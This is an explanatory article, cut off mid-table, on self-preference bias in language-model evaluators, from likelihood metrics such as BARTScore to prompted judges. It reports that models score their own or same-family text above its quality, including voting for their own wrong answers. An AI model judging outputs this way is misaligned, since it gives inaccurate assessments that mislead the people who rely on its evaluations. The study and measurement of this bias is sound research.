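# "LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators" and self-preference bias in language-model metrics

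## How a language model becomes a metric, and why it was expected to favor itself

Self-preference bias is the tendency of an evaluator built on a language model to score that model's text higher than its quality warrants. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, so it can both write text and measure how probable an existing text is. Researchers use those measurements to score machine-written summaries and translations, which increasingly come from systems built on the same models. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) tested 20 models on one another's summaries to see whether scores are inflated when the same model writes and scores a summary. Below, the generator is the model that wrote the text, and the evaluator is the model, or the metric built on it, that scores the text.

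### From word overlap to probability

Expert ratings are the most reliable way to assess texts, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and developers want a score after every change to a system. For years, that score came mostly from counting the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference, which is an example answer written by a person. BLEU is the usual metric of this kind for translation, and ROUGE is its counterpart for summaries.

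Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the reference is "The court rejected the appeal," the sentence "Judges threw out the challenge" shares only one word with it, while "The court accepted the appeal" shares four of its five, so a word-overlap metric scores the false sentence higher. References also cost money. People have to write and check them, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, and many tasks need several per item because no single wording is the right one.

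A reference-based metric scores a text by comparing it with a human-written answer. A reference-free metric uses only the source document or the question, so it works even when nobody has written an answer.

The first metrics to draw on language models, such as BERTScore, replaced exact word matching with comparing the numerical representations that a model computes for each word. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) observed in *BARTScore* that this approach doesn't use the model's output layer, which produces the probabilities. They proposed treating evaluation as a generation task, in which they give a model the source document, measure the probability it assigns to the summary as a continuation, and take a high probability as a sign of a good summary. They used BART, a model that takes one text as input and produces another.

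BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 test settings. On SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.167 with the raters' coherence scores, while a BARTScore whose BART had extra training on news summaries reached 0.448. Yuan and colleagues also saw the link between metric and system as a benefit, since a better BART-based summarizer could also serve as a better metric. They checked for bias by comparing human and BARTScore rankings of 24 summarizers, including BART. But their conclusion was about summarizers that copy sentences versus those that write new ones, and they did not discuss BART scoring its own summaries.

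### The likelihood score

BARTScore and its successors share one formula:

score(h) = Σₜ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, S)

Here h is the text being scored, and hₜ is its t-th token, which is a word or part of a word. S is the text the model is given, either the source or the reference. The term p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, S) is the probability the model assigns to that token, given S and all the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so scores are negative, and a score nearer zero is better. The weight wₜ can make some tokens count for more, but none of the schemes Yuan and colleagues tried, including ignoring very common words, did better than equal weights.

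A raw sum penalizes long texts because each extra token adds another negative number, so it matters whether the sum is divided by the text's length. The main formula in the BARTScore paper shows no division, though setting every weight to one over the length would have the same effect. The appendix formula, for a variant with added prompt phrases, does divide by the number of tokens. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes BARTScore as a plain average over tokens, and in practice it should be read that way. Exponentiating the negative of this average gives perplexity, the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model.

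The metric is reference-free when S is the source document and reference-based when S is a human-written reference. In both cases, the score measures how probable the summary is given S. Yuan and colleagues also scored the reference given the machine's text, and for some tasks they averaged the two directions.

*T5Score* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a multilingual version of the T5 model. Its formula includes the division by length, and it uses the two-way average by default. An optional second round of training on human ratings raises the probability of the better of two texts and lowers that of the worse. After that round, the evaluator's probabilities are no longer those of a model trained only to generate text.

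In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) add a written instruction to the conditioning text. To score fluency, for instance, the template includes an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of the document, and the metric is based on the probability the model assigns to the summary being assessed. They tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. The model doesn't generate a reply, so the score is still the likelihood of text it was given, even though the instruction makes GPTScore look like a conversation.

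An invented example shows why people suspected a bias. Models A and B each write a three-token summary of the same document. Model A assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to the tokens in its own summary, for a mean natural logarithm of −0.77. It assigns 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 to those in B's summary, for a mean of −1.54. Model B does the reverse, giving its own summary the higher mean.

| | A's summary | B's summary |
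|---|---|---|
| Metric built on A | −0.77 | −1.54 |
| Metric built on B | −1.54 | −0.77 |

A language model writes by picking tokens it gives high probability, and a likelihood-based metric built on the same model gives higher scores to text with high probability. Each metric therefore ranks its own model first, without measuring the quality of either summary.

The invented numbers simplify the case. A real generator may pick tokens partly at random, work from a different prompt than the metric uses, or lack the extra training that the metric's copy of the model has had. Each of these differences weakens the link between the text a model generates and the text its metric scores highly. Some of A's lead on its own metric might also be deserved if probable text tends to be good text, which is the premise that made such metrics attractive.

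### Prompted judges

The other common way to use a language model as an evaluator is to ask it for a judgment. A prompted judge is a chat model that receives one text, or two competing ones, with instructions to score or choose, and then writes a verdict such as "3" or "the first answer is better". Ito and colleagues classify this separately from probability-based scoring. A likelihood-based metric calculates the score from the probabilities of the summary's tokens, whereas a prompted judge takes the summary as input and gives the score in the few tokens of its verdict. A model that assigns a summary high probability may well give it a high score when prompted, but the method doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

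A model's verdicts and its likelihood scores can give different information about a text. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to produce both on SummEval. Its verdicts on relevance correlated with human ratings at 0.307, and combining them with its likelihood scores raised the correlation to 0.327. If that small gain is real, the likelihood scores contain some information that the verdicts do not.

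### The argument that a reference-free metric is a generator

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) turned the suspicion into a general argument. A summarizer or translator has a scoring function, which takes an input x and a candidate output y and returns a number, and a search procedure that looks for the y with the highest number. A reference-free metric also takes x and y and returns a number, so adding a search procedure makes it a generator. The best output of that generator is the y that maximizes the metric, so it gets the top score by definition, however good or bad it is. The argument doesn't apply to reference-based metrics, because they also need the human answer, which a generator does not have when it writes.

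If the argument holds, a leaderboard that runs on a reference-free metric will rank the metric's own model first. Other systems can move up by becoming more like that model, and a translation better than the model's can lose points for being different.

Deutsch and colleagues tested this on three metrics. Prism-src, which Brian Thompson and Matt Post introduced in 2020, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model, given the source sentence. COMET-QE is trained on many human ratings of translations to predict new ones. QuestEval generates questions from a document and its summary and checks whether the two texts give the same answers.

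For Prism-src the search is easy, because the underlying model can translate the sentence. One German source sentence says that a man is not ill and only has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". The human translator wrote "he only has quite a hangover", which Prism-src scored at −1.6. The metric's own model produced "he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave each token of the cat version a typical probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the correct version. In a second example, a word-for-word translation of an idiom scored −0.4, while the human translation scored −4.8.

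The problem extended beyond odd sentences. On German-to-English data from WMT 2019, an annual translation competition, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human reference translations. The translations that maximized Prism-src were only about average according to BLEURT, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of these optimized translations and used reference-based metrics as a substitute, so this estimate of their quality is provisional.

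For broader evidence, they took the highest-scoring output their search could find for each metric and measured how closely each competing system's output resembled it. The average correlation between this resemblance and the metric's own scores for the systems was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Scoring a system with one of these metrics is therefore roughly the same as measuring how closely its output resembles the metric's top-scoring text.

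That is striking, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A good system's translations will tend to resemble any decent translation, including the metric's own, and to deserve high scores. Translation quality could therefore raise both numbers, and the correlations do not control for it. The hangover sentence is less open to this problem because anyone can see which translation is wrong, though it is a single example chosen to make the point.

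The phrase "its own best output" also covers two different things. For Prism-src, it means what the underlying model would write if someone asked it to translate. COMET-QE doesn't produce translations, so its "best output" was whichever of another system's candidate translations it scored highest. Selecting translations this way raised the German-to-English score from 0.347, the best in the competition, to 0.478. A prompted judge that works without a reference must also give some text its highest verdict, so the formal argument applies, but it doesn't show that the judge would have written that text. The existence of a top-scoring text implies self-preference only when the score is a likelihood.

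### A contrary result in translation

A year earlier, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had tested whether self-preference distorted actual rankings and found that it did not. They used the Prism-src method, scaled up to 1.8 billion parameters, and took self-preference for granted, writing that "Clearly, the evaluating system will prefer its own output". They wanted to know how different a system has to be from the evaluator to get a fair score.

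Agrawal and colleagues had the outputs of the WMT 2019 systems but not the systems themselves, so they had their scoring model translate the same texts and used BLEU to measure how much its translations overlapped with each competitor's. If the metric favored translations similar to the model's own, it should rank the closest system higher than human raters had, and the farthest lower. Some of the metric's errors fit this pattern, and others went the opposite way. The researchers suggested that their model, trained on 39 languages at once, was too unlike most of the competitors for closeness to matter, and a check of average overlap did show that it was an outlier for most language pairs.

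They also had evidence against the idea that a metric fails on systems better than its own model. Their model's translations had middling BLEU scores. But when used as a metric, without reference translations, the model correctly ordered 88% of the 885 pairs of systems that human raters had clearly told apart. BLEU, which uses references, correctly ordered 87%.

Deutsch and colleagues replied that the two results are compatible. They argued that the high correlations show the bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues had merely found no sign that it harmed the rankings. But if bias means credit beyond what quality warrants, a comparison with human rankings is the right kind of test, and only Agrawal and colleagues ran one. Their test was weak, because it looked at just the closest and the farthest system for each language pair, the evaluator resembled almost none of the competitors, and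 its own translations were not included. Neither paper compared the score a model gives its own text with the score that text deserves.

The 2022 argument leaves the size of the bias open. A model that gets the top score by definition could lead by a hundredth of a point or by enough to reorder a leaderboard. The argument is also vague about which related models benefit. Deutsch and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to share tendencies and so to score higher on one another's metrics, but the formula does not show whether this advantage extends to a larger model in the same series, or to a different model with the same extra training.

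Self-preference is hardest to predict from theory alone when a metric uses human-written references. A likelihood-based metric that conditions on a reference still adds up its own model's probabilities, but the text it ranks highest is now the model's paraphrase of the reference rather than its summary of the source. The model's summary therefore no longer wins by definition, though the model's habits of phrasing could still raise its score.

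## What Liu, Moosavi and Lin did and found

Liu and colleagues tested the suspicion directly. They had 20 language models summarize the same news articles, then used each model as a metric to score all 20 sets of summaries. This crossed panel produces a grid of scores, with each model's scores for its own summaries on the diagonal. They ran the panel both with and without human-written references, so it also covers the case where theory least settles what to expect.

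### Twenty models in two roles

The models date from 2019 to 2023 and belong to six families: BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 (T5 trained further to follow instructions) and Cohere's Command. Some were also fine-tuned, or trained further, on example summaries from one of two news collections, either CNN/DailyMail, where each summary is a few bullet points joined into a paragraph, or XSUM, where each is a single sentence.

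The six BART models come in two sizes, and each size has an untuned version, one tuned on CNN/DailyMail and one tuned on XSUM. Seven T5 models vary in the same way, with some combinations missing. The rest were not fine-tuned for summarization: three sizes of GPT-2, a GPT-3 model called Curie, two sizes of FLAN-T5, and Command. Each model summarized 500 randomly chosen articles from each collection, for 20,000 summaries in all.

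Liu and colleagues used only likelihood-based metrics as evaluators and did not prompt any model to give a verdict in words. Their version of T5Score lacks the optional training on human ratings, because nobody had released a model with that training.

The prompts used without references make a strong diagonal more likely. Each evaluator received the same prompt that the model had used to write, such as the article followed by "TL;DR:" for GPT-2. When a model evaluated its own summary, it therefore calculated the summary's probability under almost the same conditions that had produced it. With references, the untuned evaluators received the human summary and a cue such as "Paraphrase:", so their task differed from the generator's.

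### What the rescaling hides

Log-probabilities from different models do not share a common scale, so Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores:

rescaled score = (Xᵢⱼ − minᵢ Xᵢⱼ) / (maxᵢ Xᵢⱼ − minᵢ Xᵢⱼ)

Here Xᵢⱼ is the score that evaluator j gives to generator i. The generator that an evaluator scores lowest gets 0, the one it scores highest gets 1, and the others fall in between. This makes 20 evaluators easy to show in one picture, but it discards the size of the differences, as some invented averages show:

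| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1, raw | −2.0 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Evaluator 1, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Evaluator 2, raw | −2.00 | −2.02 | −2.05 |
| Evaluator 2, rescaled | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Evaluator 1's raw scores are spread 20 times as widely as Evaluator 2's, but after rescaling, both rows run from 0 to 1. Generator C therefore gets a 0 in Evaluator 2's row, even though Evaluator 2's raw scores for the three generators barely differ.

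The rescaled numbers also depend on which other generators are in the panel. Without generator C, B's score from Evaluator 1 would fall from 0.9 to 0, even though B's summaries and the evaluator had not changed. A score of 1 on the diagonal therefore means that an evaluator ranked its own model first among these 20, whether by a wide or a narrow margin.

### The diagonal and the blocks

The paper presents the results as heatmaps, with darker cells showing higher rescaled scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the diagonal is dark with and without references, but more clearly without them. It is also dark on XSUM without references. The effect is strongest when the generator and evaluator match in both size and fine-tuning.

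The dark areas extend beyond the diagonal. T5 generators, tuned or not, tend to score higher on T5-based evaluators than on those built on BART, GPT or Command. This produces a dark rectangle in the middle of the grid. BART generators show a similar pattern with BART-based evaluators. This looks like same-family preference, in which an evaluator gives higher scores to text from a related model.

Shared fine-tuning data also mattered, and in one comparison it outweighed a shared model family. T5 evaluators tuned on XSUM scored summaries from BART models tuned on XSUM above those from untuned T5 models, even when the articles came from CNN/DailyMail. Tuning on XSUM may mostly have taught the models to write one short sentence, so this result is hard to separate from the effect of length.

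Summary length also had a large effect on scores. Liu and colleagues correlated each evaluator's reference-free scores with the number of words in the summaries. BART- and GPTScore-based evaluators tended to give longer summaries higher scores, except for those tuned on XSUM, which tended to give them lower scores. T5 evaluators tended to favor shorter summaries and gave Command's long ones low scores. The pattern was weaker in reference-based scores.

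The paper's scoring formula does not divide by length, but the positive correlations between score and length suggest that the BART and GPTScore evaluators averaged over tokens in practice.

### Raw scores from an earlier experiment

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already published a smaller version of the experiment in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, reporting what they called self-evaluation bias in metrics built on BART, T5 and GPT-2. Liu and colleagues describe their own result as "a new type of bias" and cite the earlier paper only for other weaknesses of automatic metrics. The 2022 paper is useful here because it gives the scores without rescaling.

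He and colleagues tuned two BART and two T5 models on CNN/DailyMail and used each as both generator and evaluator, without references. Scores nearer zero are better:

| Evaluator | Score for its own text | Best score for another model's text | Lead of its own text | Spread among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.361 (BART-large) | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| BART-large | −0.278 | −0.357 (BART-base) | 0.079 | 0.033 |
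| T5-small | −0.227 | −0.359 (BART-base) | 0.132 | 0.038 |
| T5-base | −0.226 | −0.331 (T5-small) | 0.105 | 0.013 |

Each evaluator gave its own model the best score. In every row, that model's lead is more than twice the whole spread among the other three generators, so rescaling did not produce the diagonal, at least for this small panel.

The same experiment gives much less support for same-family preference. He and colleagues wrote that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, and the BART-large evaluator did score BART-base above both T5 models. But the BART-base and T5-base evaluators scored models from their own family higher by less than 0.01, and T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's.

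Liu, Moosavi and Lin also had three sizes of GPT-2 continue Wikipedia text, and used an outside model, OPT-2.7b, as an additional evaluator. OPT scored the largest GPT-2's text best and the smallest one's worst, as most researchers would expect. The smallest GPT-2 instead ranked its own text first and the largest model's last. An evaluator that only recognized good writing would not have reversed the order. This comparison comes closer than the summary experiment to separating bias from quality, though it relies on OPT's scores and the general belief that larger models write better, not on human ratings.

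### The check against human ratings

A model may score its own summaries highly because they are good. To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring on two datasets with human judgments, one for each setting.

For the reference-free setting, Liu, Moosavi and Lin used the dataset from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts agreed only moderately at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited large disagreements and could see one another's scores. Crowd workers rated the same summaries, and their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

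Averaged over the four qualities, the expert ratings were 4.57 for BART, 4.52 for T5 and 3.57 for GPT-2, so BART and T5 were practically tied. The automatic evaluators' scores separated the two, largely by model family. T5-based evaluators gave T5's summaries higher scores than other evaluators did, while BART's summaries did better on BARTScore and GPTScore.

The SummEval result is the paper's best evidence that something other than quality affects the scores. According to a footnote, however, only certain versions of T5Score ranked the T5 model higher on SummEval, and only in the reference-based setting. The main text discusses SummEval as the reference-free check, so it is unclear how much of the T5 result holds without references. SummEval's summaries also came from the developers of each system, and may not have come from the same versions of BART and T5 that Liu and colleagues used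 as evaluators. This makes the comparison more a test of whether evaluators favor their own model family than of whether they favor their own output.

For the reference-based setting they used RoSE, which Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (a different Liu) introduced in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). Its creators broke each human-written summary into short single facts, and crowd workers marked which ones appeared in a machine's summary. The score is the share of facts found. On the 100 articles used here, BART's summaries averaged 0.37 and GPT-3's averaged 0.27.

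Those two numbers don't establish which model writes better summaries. When Liu, Fabbri and colleagues asked people to rate summaries against the article instead of the reference, GPT-3 scored higher than BART, 3.76 out of 5 to 3.52. An evaluator that ranks GPT-3 above BART could therefore be called biased according to the reference-based ratings and correct according to the article-based ones. Also, the GPT-3 model in RoSE is text-davinci-002, while the GPT-3 evaluator in the panel is Curie, so no GPT-3 model scored its own text on this collection.

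Liu and colleagues then correlated the evaluators' scores with the human ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the summaries in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. These are the Spearman correlations for six of the 20 evaluators:

| Evaluator | Coherence (SummEval) | Consistency (SummEval) | Facts found (RoSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 0.193 | 0.228 | 0.488 |
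| BART-base, tuned on XSUM | 0.170 | −0.103 | 0.150 |
| T5-small, untuned | 0.208 | 0.547 | 0.396 |
| GPT-2 | 0.103 | 0.154 | 0.375 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.248 | 0.550 | 0.433 |
| Command | 0.136 | 0.520 | 0.384 |

The highest correlation Liu, Moosavi and Lin report is 0.550, for FLAN-T5-XL. They suggest that inflated scores for an evaluator's own model may contribute to these low correlations, but say the samples are too small and leave out too many of their generators to support a firm conclusion.

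That caution is justified. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated that 100 articles give only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference in human scores between two similar summarizers. Weak correlations are also poor evidence of self-preference. ROUGE contains no language model to favor, yet on SummEval it too agrees only weakly with the experts about coherence. The ratings also make a strong correlation hard to obtain, since the median for both BART and T5 is 4.67 out of 5.

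### Do all the evaluators favor their own model?

The heatmaps don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that self-bias is present "across all assessed evaluators". Each evaluator's scores rank 20 generators, and a generator can rank high, producing a dark cell on the diagonal, because it writes well, because its summaries have a length the evaluator rewards, or because the evaluator shares its habits of phrasing.

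The GPTScore evaluators also gave high scores to BART generators, which self-preference can't explain. Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to length, since the untuned BART models and those tuned on CNN/DailyMail write some of the longest summaries in the panel. But if length raises BART's scores on GPTScore, it probably raises them on BARTScore too, and part of BARTScore's apparent self-preference would then be due to length.

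The same thing can happen with modern chat models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own and one another's choices of story elements on a scale of 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own choices an average of 4.88 and the other models' choices 3.79, the largest such gap of the ten. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's choices among the best, so the gap on its own doesn't show strong self-preference.

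Holding the text fixed and changing the evaluator avoids this problem. If T5-based evaluators rank T5's summaries higher than other evaluators do, the quality of the summaries can't be the reason, because the summaries are the same. Liu and colleagues make this comparison, and their result, the T5 block, is better evidence than the diagonal alone.

Length remains a rival explanation. T5 evaluators give shorter summaries higher scores, so they would favor any generator that writes briefly, whatever its family. The paper measures the effect of length separately but does not adjust the family comparison for it or test whether the higher scores on the diagonal are statistically significant. The panel is evidence that likelihood-based metrics tend to favor their own models' output, and the raw scores from He and colleagues make this more credible. It does not show how large the bias is or that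 each of the 20 evaluators has it.

### The recommendation and its limits

The paper's main advice is not to evaluate a generator with a metric built on the same underlying model. Liu and colleagues also advise against using models tuned on XSUM as evaluators, except for summaries in XSUM's one-sentence style, and warn that many current metrics give longer outputs higher scores.

If the T5 and BART blocks are real, avoiding the identical model isn't enough. A BART-based metric would be a poor way to compare a BART summarizer with a T5 one, even if neither used the metric's exact version of BART. He and colleagues had already made the broader recommendation not to use a metric based on one type of model to compare systems built on different types, or at least to add reference-based metrics when doing so.

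Liu and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied only summarization, their human ratings covered few summaries, and more generators and evaluators would have strengthened the experiment. A further limit is that all 20 evaluators score text by its probability. This matters more today, when many researchers evaluate text by asking a chat model for a verdict.

### How later papers cite it

The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in August 2024, and later authors often cite it for claims about prompted judges. Chae and colleagues cite it when they define self-preference as the tendency of an "LLM judge" to favor its own outputs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, credit it with "demonstrating that ego-driven score inflation is systematic rather than stochastic". The original experiment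 did not use the kind of judge they study, and it included no test to distinguish systematic inflation from chance.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites "LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators" and three other papers for the claim that GPT-4 may favor GPT-4-based systems even where human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality. GPT-4 was not among the 20 models Liu, Moosavi and Lin studied. Their paper does fit well with the general mechanism Dietz and colleagues describe, in which an evaluator equates quality with the likelihood of each token.

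Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, notice that the evaluators were unusual but describe them as "judges trained on encoding-based representations". That description fits BERTScore better than the metrics in the panel, which use output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues used public models that they did not train. Roytburg and colleagues also criticize the early studies as a group because a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may simply be right. That criticism does apply to Liu and colleagues' study.

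## Do judges still favor their own text once quality is controlled?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) looked for self-preference in prompted judges. They had both people and chat models choose between six models' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models. The researchers concluded that their data were too few and the differences too small to say whether the bias existed. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style can change its quality.

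A high self-win rate is weak evidence of bias without an outside measure of quality. A judge that picks its own answer 80% of the time looks fair if its answer is better 80% of the time, but matching rates can still hide a bias. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it in 70 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20. The totals match, but the judge picked its own answer 10 times when it wasn't better.

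### Questions with a known right answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) counted judges' justified and unjustified votes for their own answers separately. They used math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+), so that an answer key or a test run could supply the gold label, an outside verdict on which answer is right. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents and saw every pair in both orders.

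Two of their measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself in which its answer was the right one.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs the judge should have lost in which it voted for itself anyway.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B scored 97% on the first measure and 86% on the second. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, a judge's own answer might be right in 960 and wrong in 40. If it votes for itself in 950 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it also voted for 85% of its own wrong answers.

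Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. But stronger models were more likely to favor their own answers when those answers were wrong, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

A judge that got a problem wrong may not be able to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote it. If it wrongly concludes that the answer is 12, it will probably vote for any solution that reaches 12. The 86% figure therefore reflects both self-preference and error.

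Roytburg and colleagues separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

Δ(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

Here x is the question, o_J is judge J's own wrong answer, o_K is another model's wrong answer, and o_R is the better answer each is compared with. The function s gives the probability that J votes for the first answer listed over the second. If the judge is only confused, it should vote for both wrong answers equally often, so Δ should average zero. A positive average means the judge favors its own text. On tasks without an answer key, "wrong" means that other models had judged the answer worse than the one it was compared with.

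They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% per experiment, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge backed other models' mistakes more often than its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

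The average also obscures that the remaining bias was greater in the larger Qwen and Llama models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, which is 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This surplus grew with each larger version of Qwen2.5, starting at 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.3-70B had a surplus of 23.3 points, while Llama-3.1-8B had almost none. However, the two largest surpluses are based on only 50 and 58 wrong answers, because strong models make few mistakes.

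The result was the opposite for news summaries. GPT-4 chose its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries 17.8 points less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries. The control is weakest here because the matching ensures only that both summaries lost to the same opponent, and one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The control also relies on another model, GPT-5, to decide which summaries were inferior. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, such as using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent but less precise results.

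The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues used the stand-in answers as a baseline, reasoning first reduced self-preference in some models but often increased it in Qwen models.

### Comparing judges on the same text

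*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a crossed panel can separate quality from preference without an answer key, which most of what people ask judges to score lacks. The judges and candidates came from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and the judges made 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. No judge scored its own text, so the study measures same-family preference.

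Their method starts by splitting the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall mean, aⱼ is how generous judge j is in general, and b_c is how well candidate c does across all judges. The quantity of interest is γ_jc, the extra support that judge j gives candidate c. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each candidate. Every comparison divides one point between two answers, so each judge's average is 0.5 and aⱼ is zero.

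The obvious test is to take one judge family, f, and subtract its average support for the other three families from its support for its own. Because the b terms sum to zero, the other three average −b_f/3, and the same holds for γ. The result is:

(b_f + γ_ff) − (−b_f/3 − γ_ff/3) = 4/3 · (b_f + γ_ff)

Candidate quality, b_f, is still in the answer, so a judge from a strong family will look biased even if it is fair. The alternative is to take one candidate family and subtract the other judges' average support for it from its own judge's support. Now b_f appears on both sides and cancels:

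γ_ff − (−γ_ff/3) = 4/3 · γ_ff

The factor of 4/3 arises because points are limited. When the other judges favor their own families, they have fewer points left for this one, which widens the gap.

The correction changes the picture considerably. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, an apparent bias of 0.160. For Yi, the same calculation gives −0.004. Comparing judges on the same candidate gives both families the same result:

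| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Before quality was controlled, Qwen looked biased because its answers were the best in the panel, and Yi looked fair because its answers were the worst. With quality controlled, judges still favor their own text by an average of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). If anything, the method understates this preference, because it recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after the answers swapped places, which happened in 55% of pairs.

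Two researchers labeled answer pairs for quality without knowing which models had written them. On the 248 usable pairs where they agreed, adding their verdict to a regression barely changed the same-family coefficient, which rose from 0.370 to 0.382. If judges favored their own family's answers because those answers were better, the coefficient should have fallen. But the researchers agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so their labels are a noisy measure of quality.

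Length could still explain why judges appear to favor their own text, as it could for the T5 evaluators in the 20-model grid, because comparing judges removes only the preferences that all judges share to the same degree. Awuni and colleagues adjust for length, but their adjustment assumes that length affects every judge equally.

Awuni and colleagues also recorded how probable each answer was under the judge's own model, which connects prompted judges to the older likelihood-based metrics. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable. When they added this likelihood to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

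They do not claim that likelihood causes 61% of the preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added, and a common cause could make an answer both more probable and more highly rated. But the result fits *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which reports that judges rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, whoever wrote it.

### Newer models on clinical questions

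In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered the same 620 questions, which practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria and ranked them, without seeing which model had written which.

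The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer, as the corrected method of Awuni and colleagues does. It takes the average rank the other seven judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight ranked their own answers higher. The difference was about the same, 1.26 places, when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without the five criteria. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

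Ansari and colleagues also compared scores and counted how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The measures disagree sharply. In this table, the average ranks follow from the published win rates and leads:

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Lead in places | Difference in score (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
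| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
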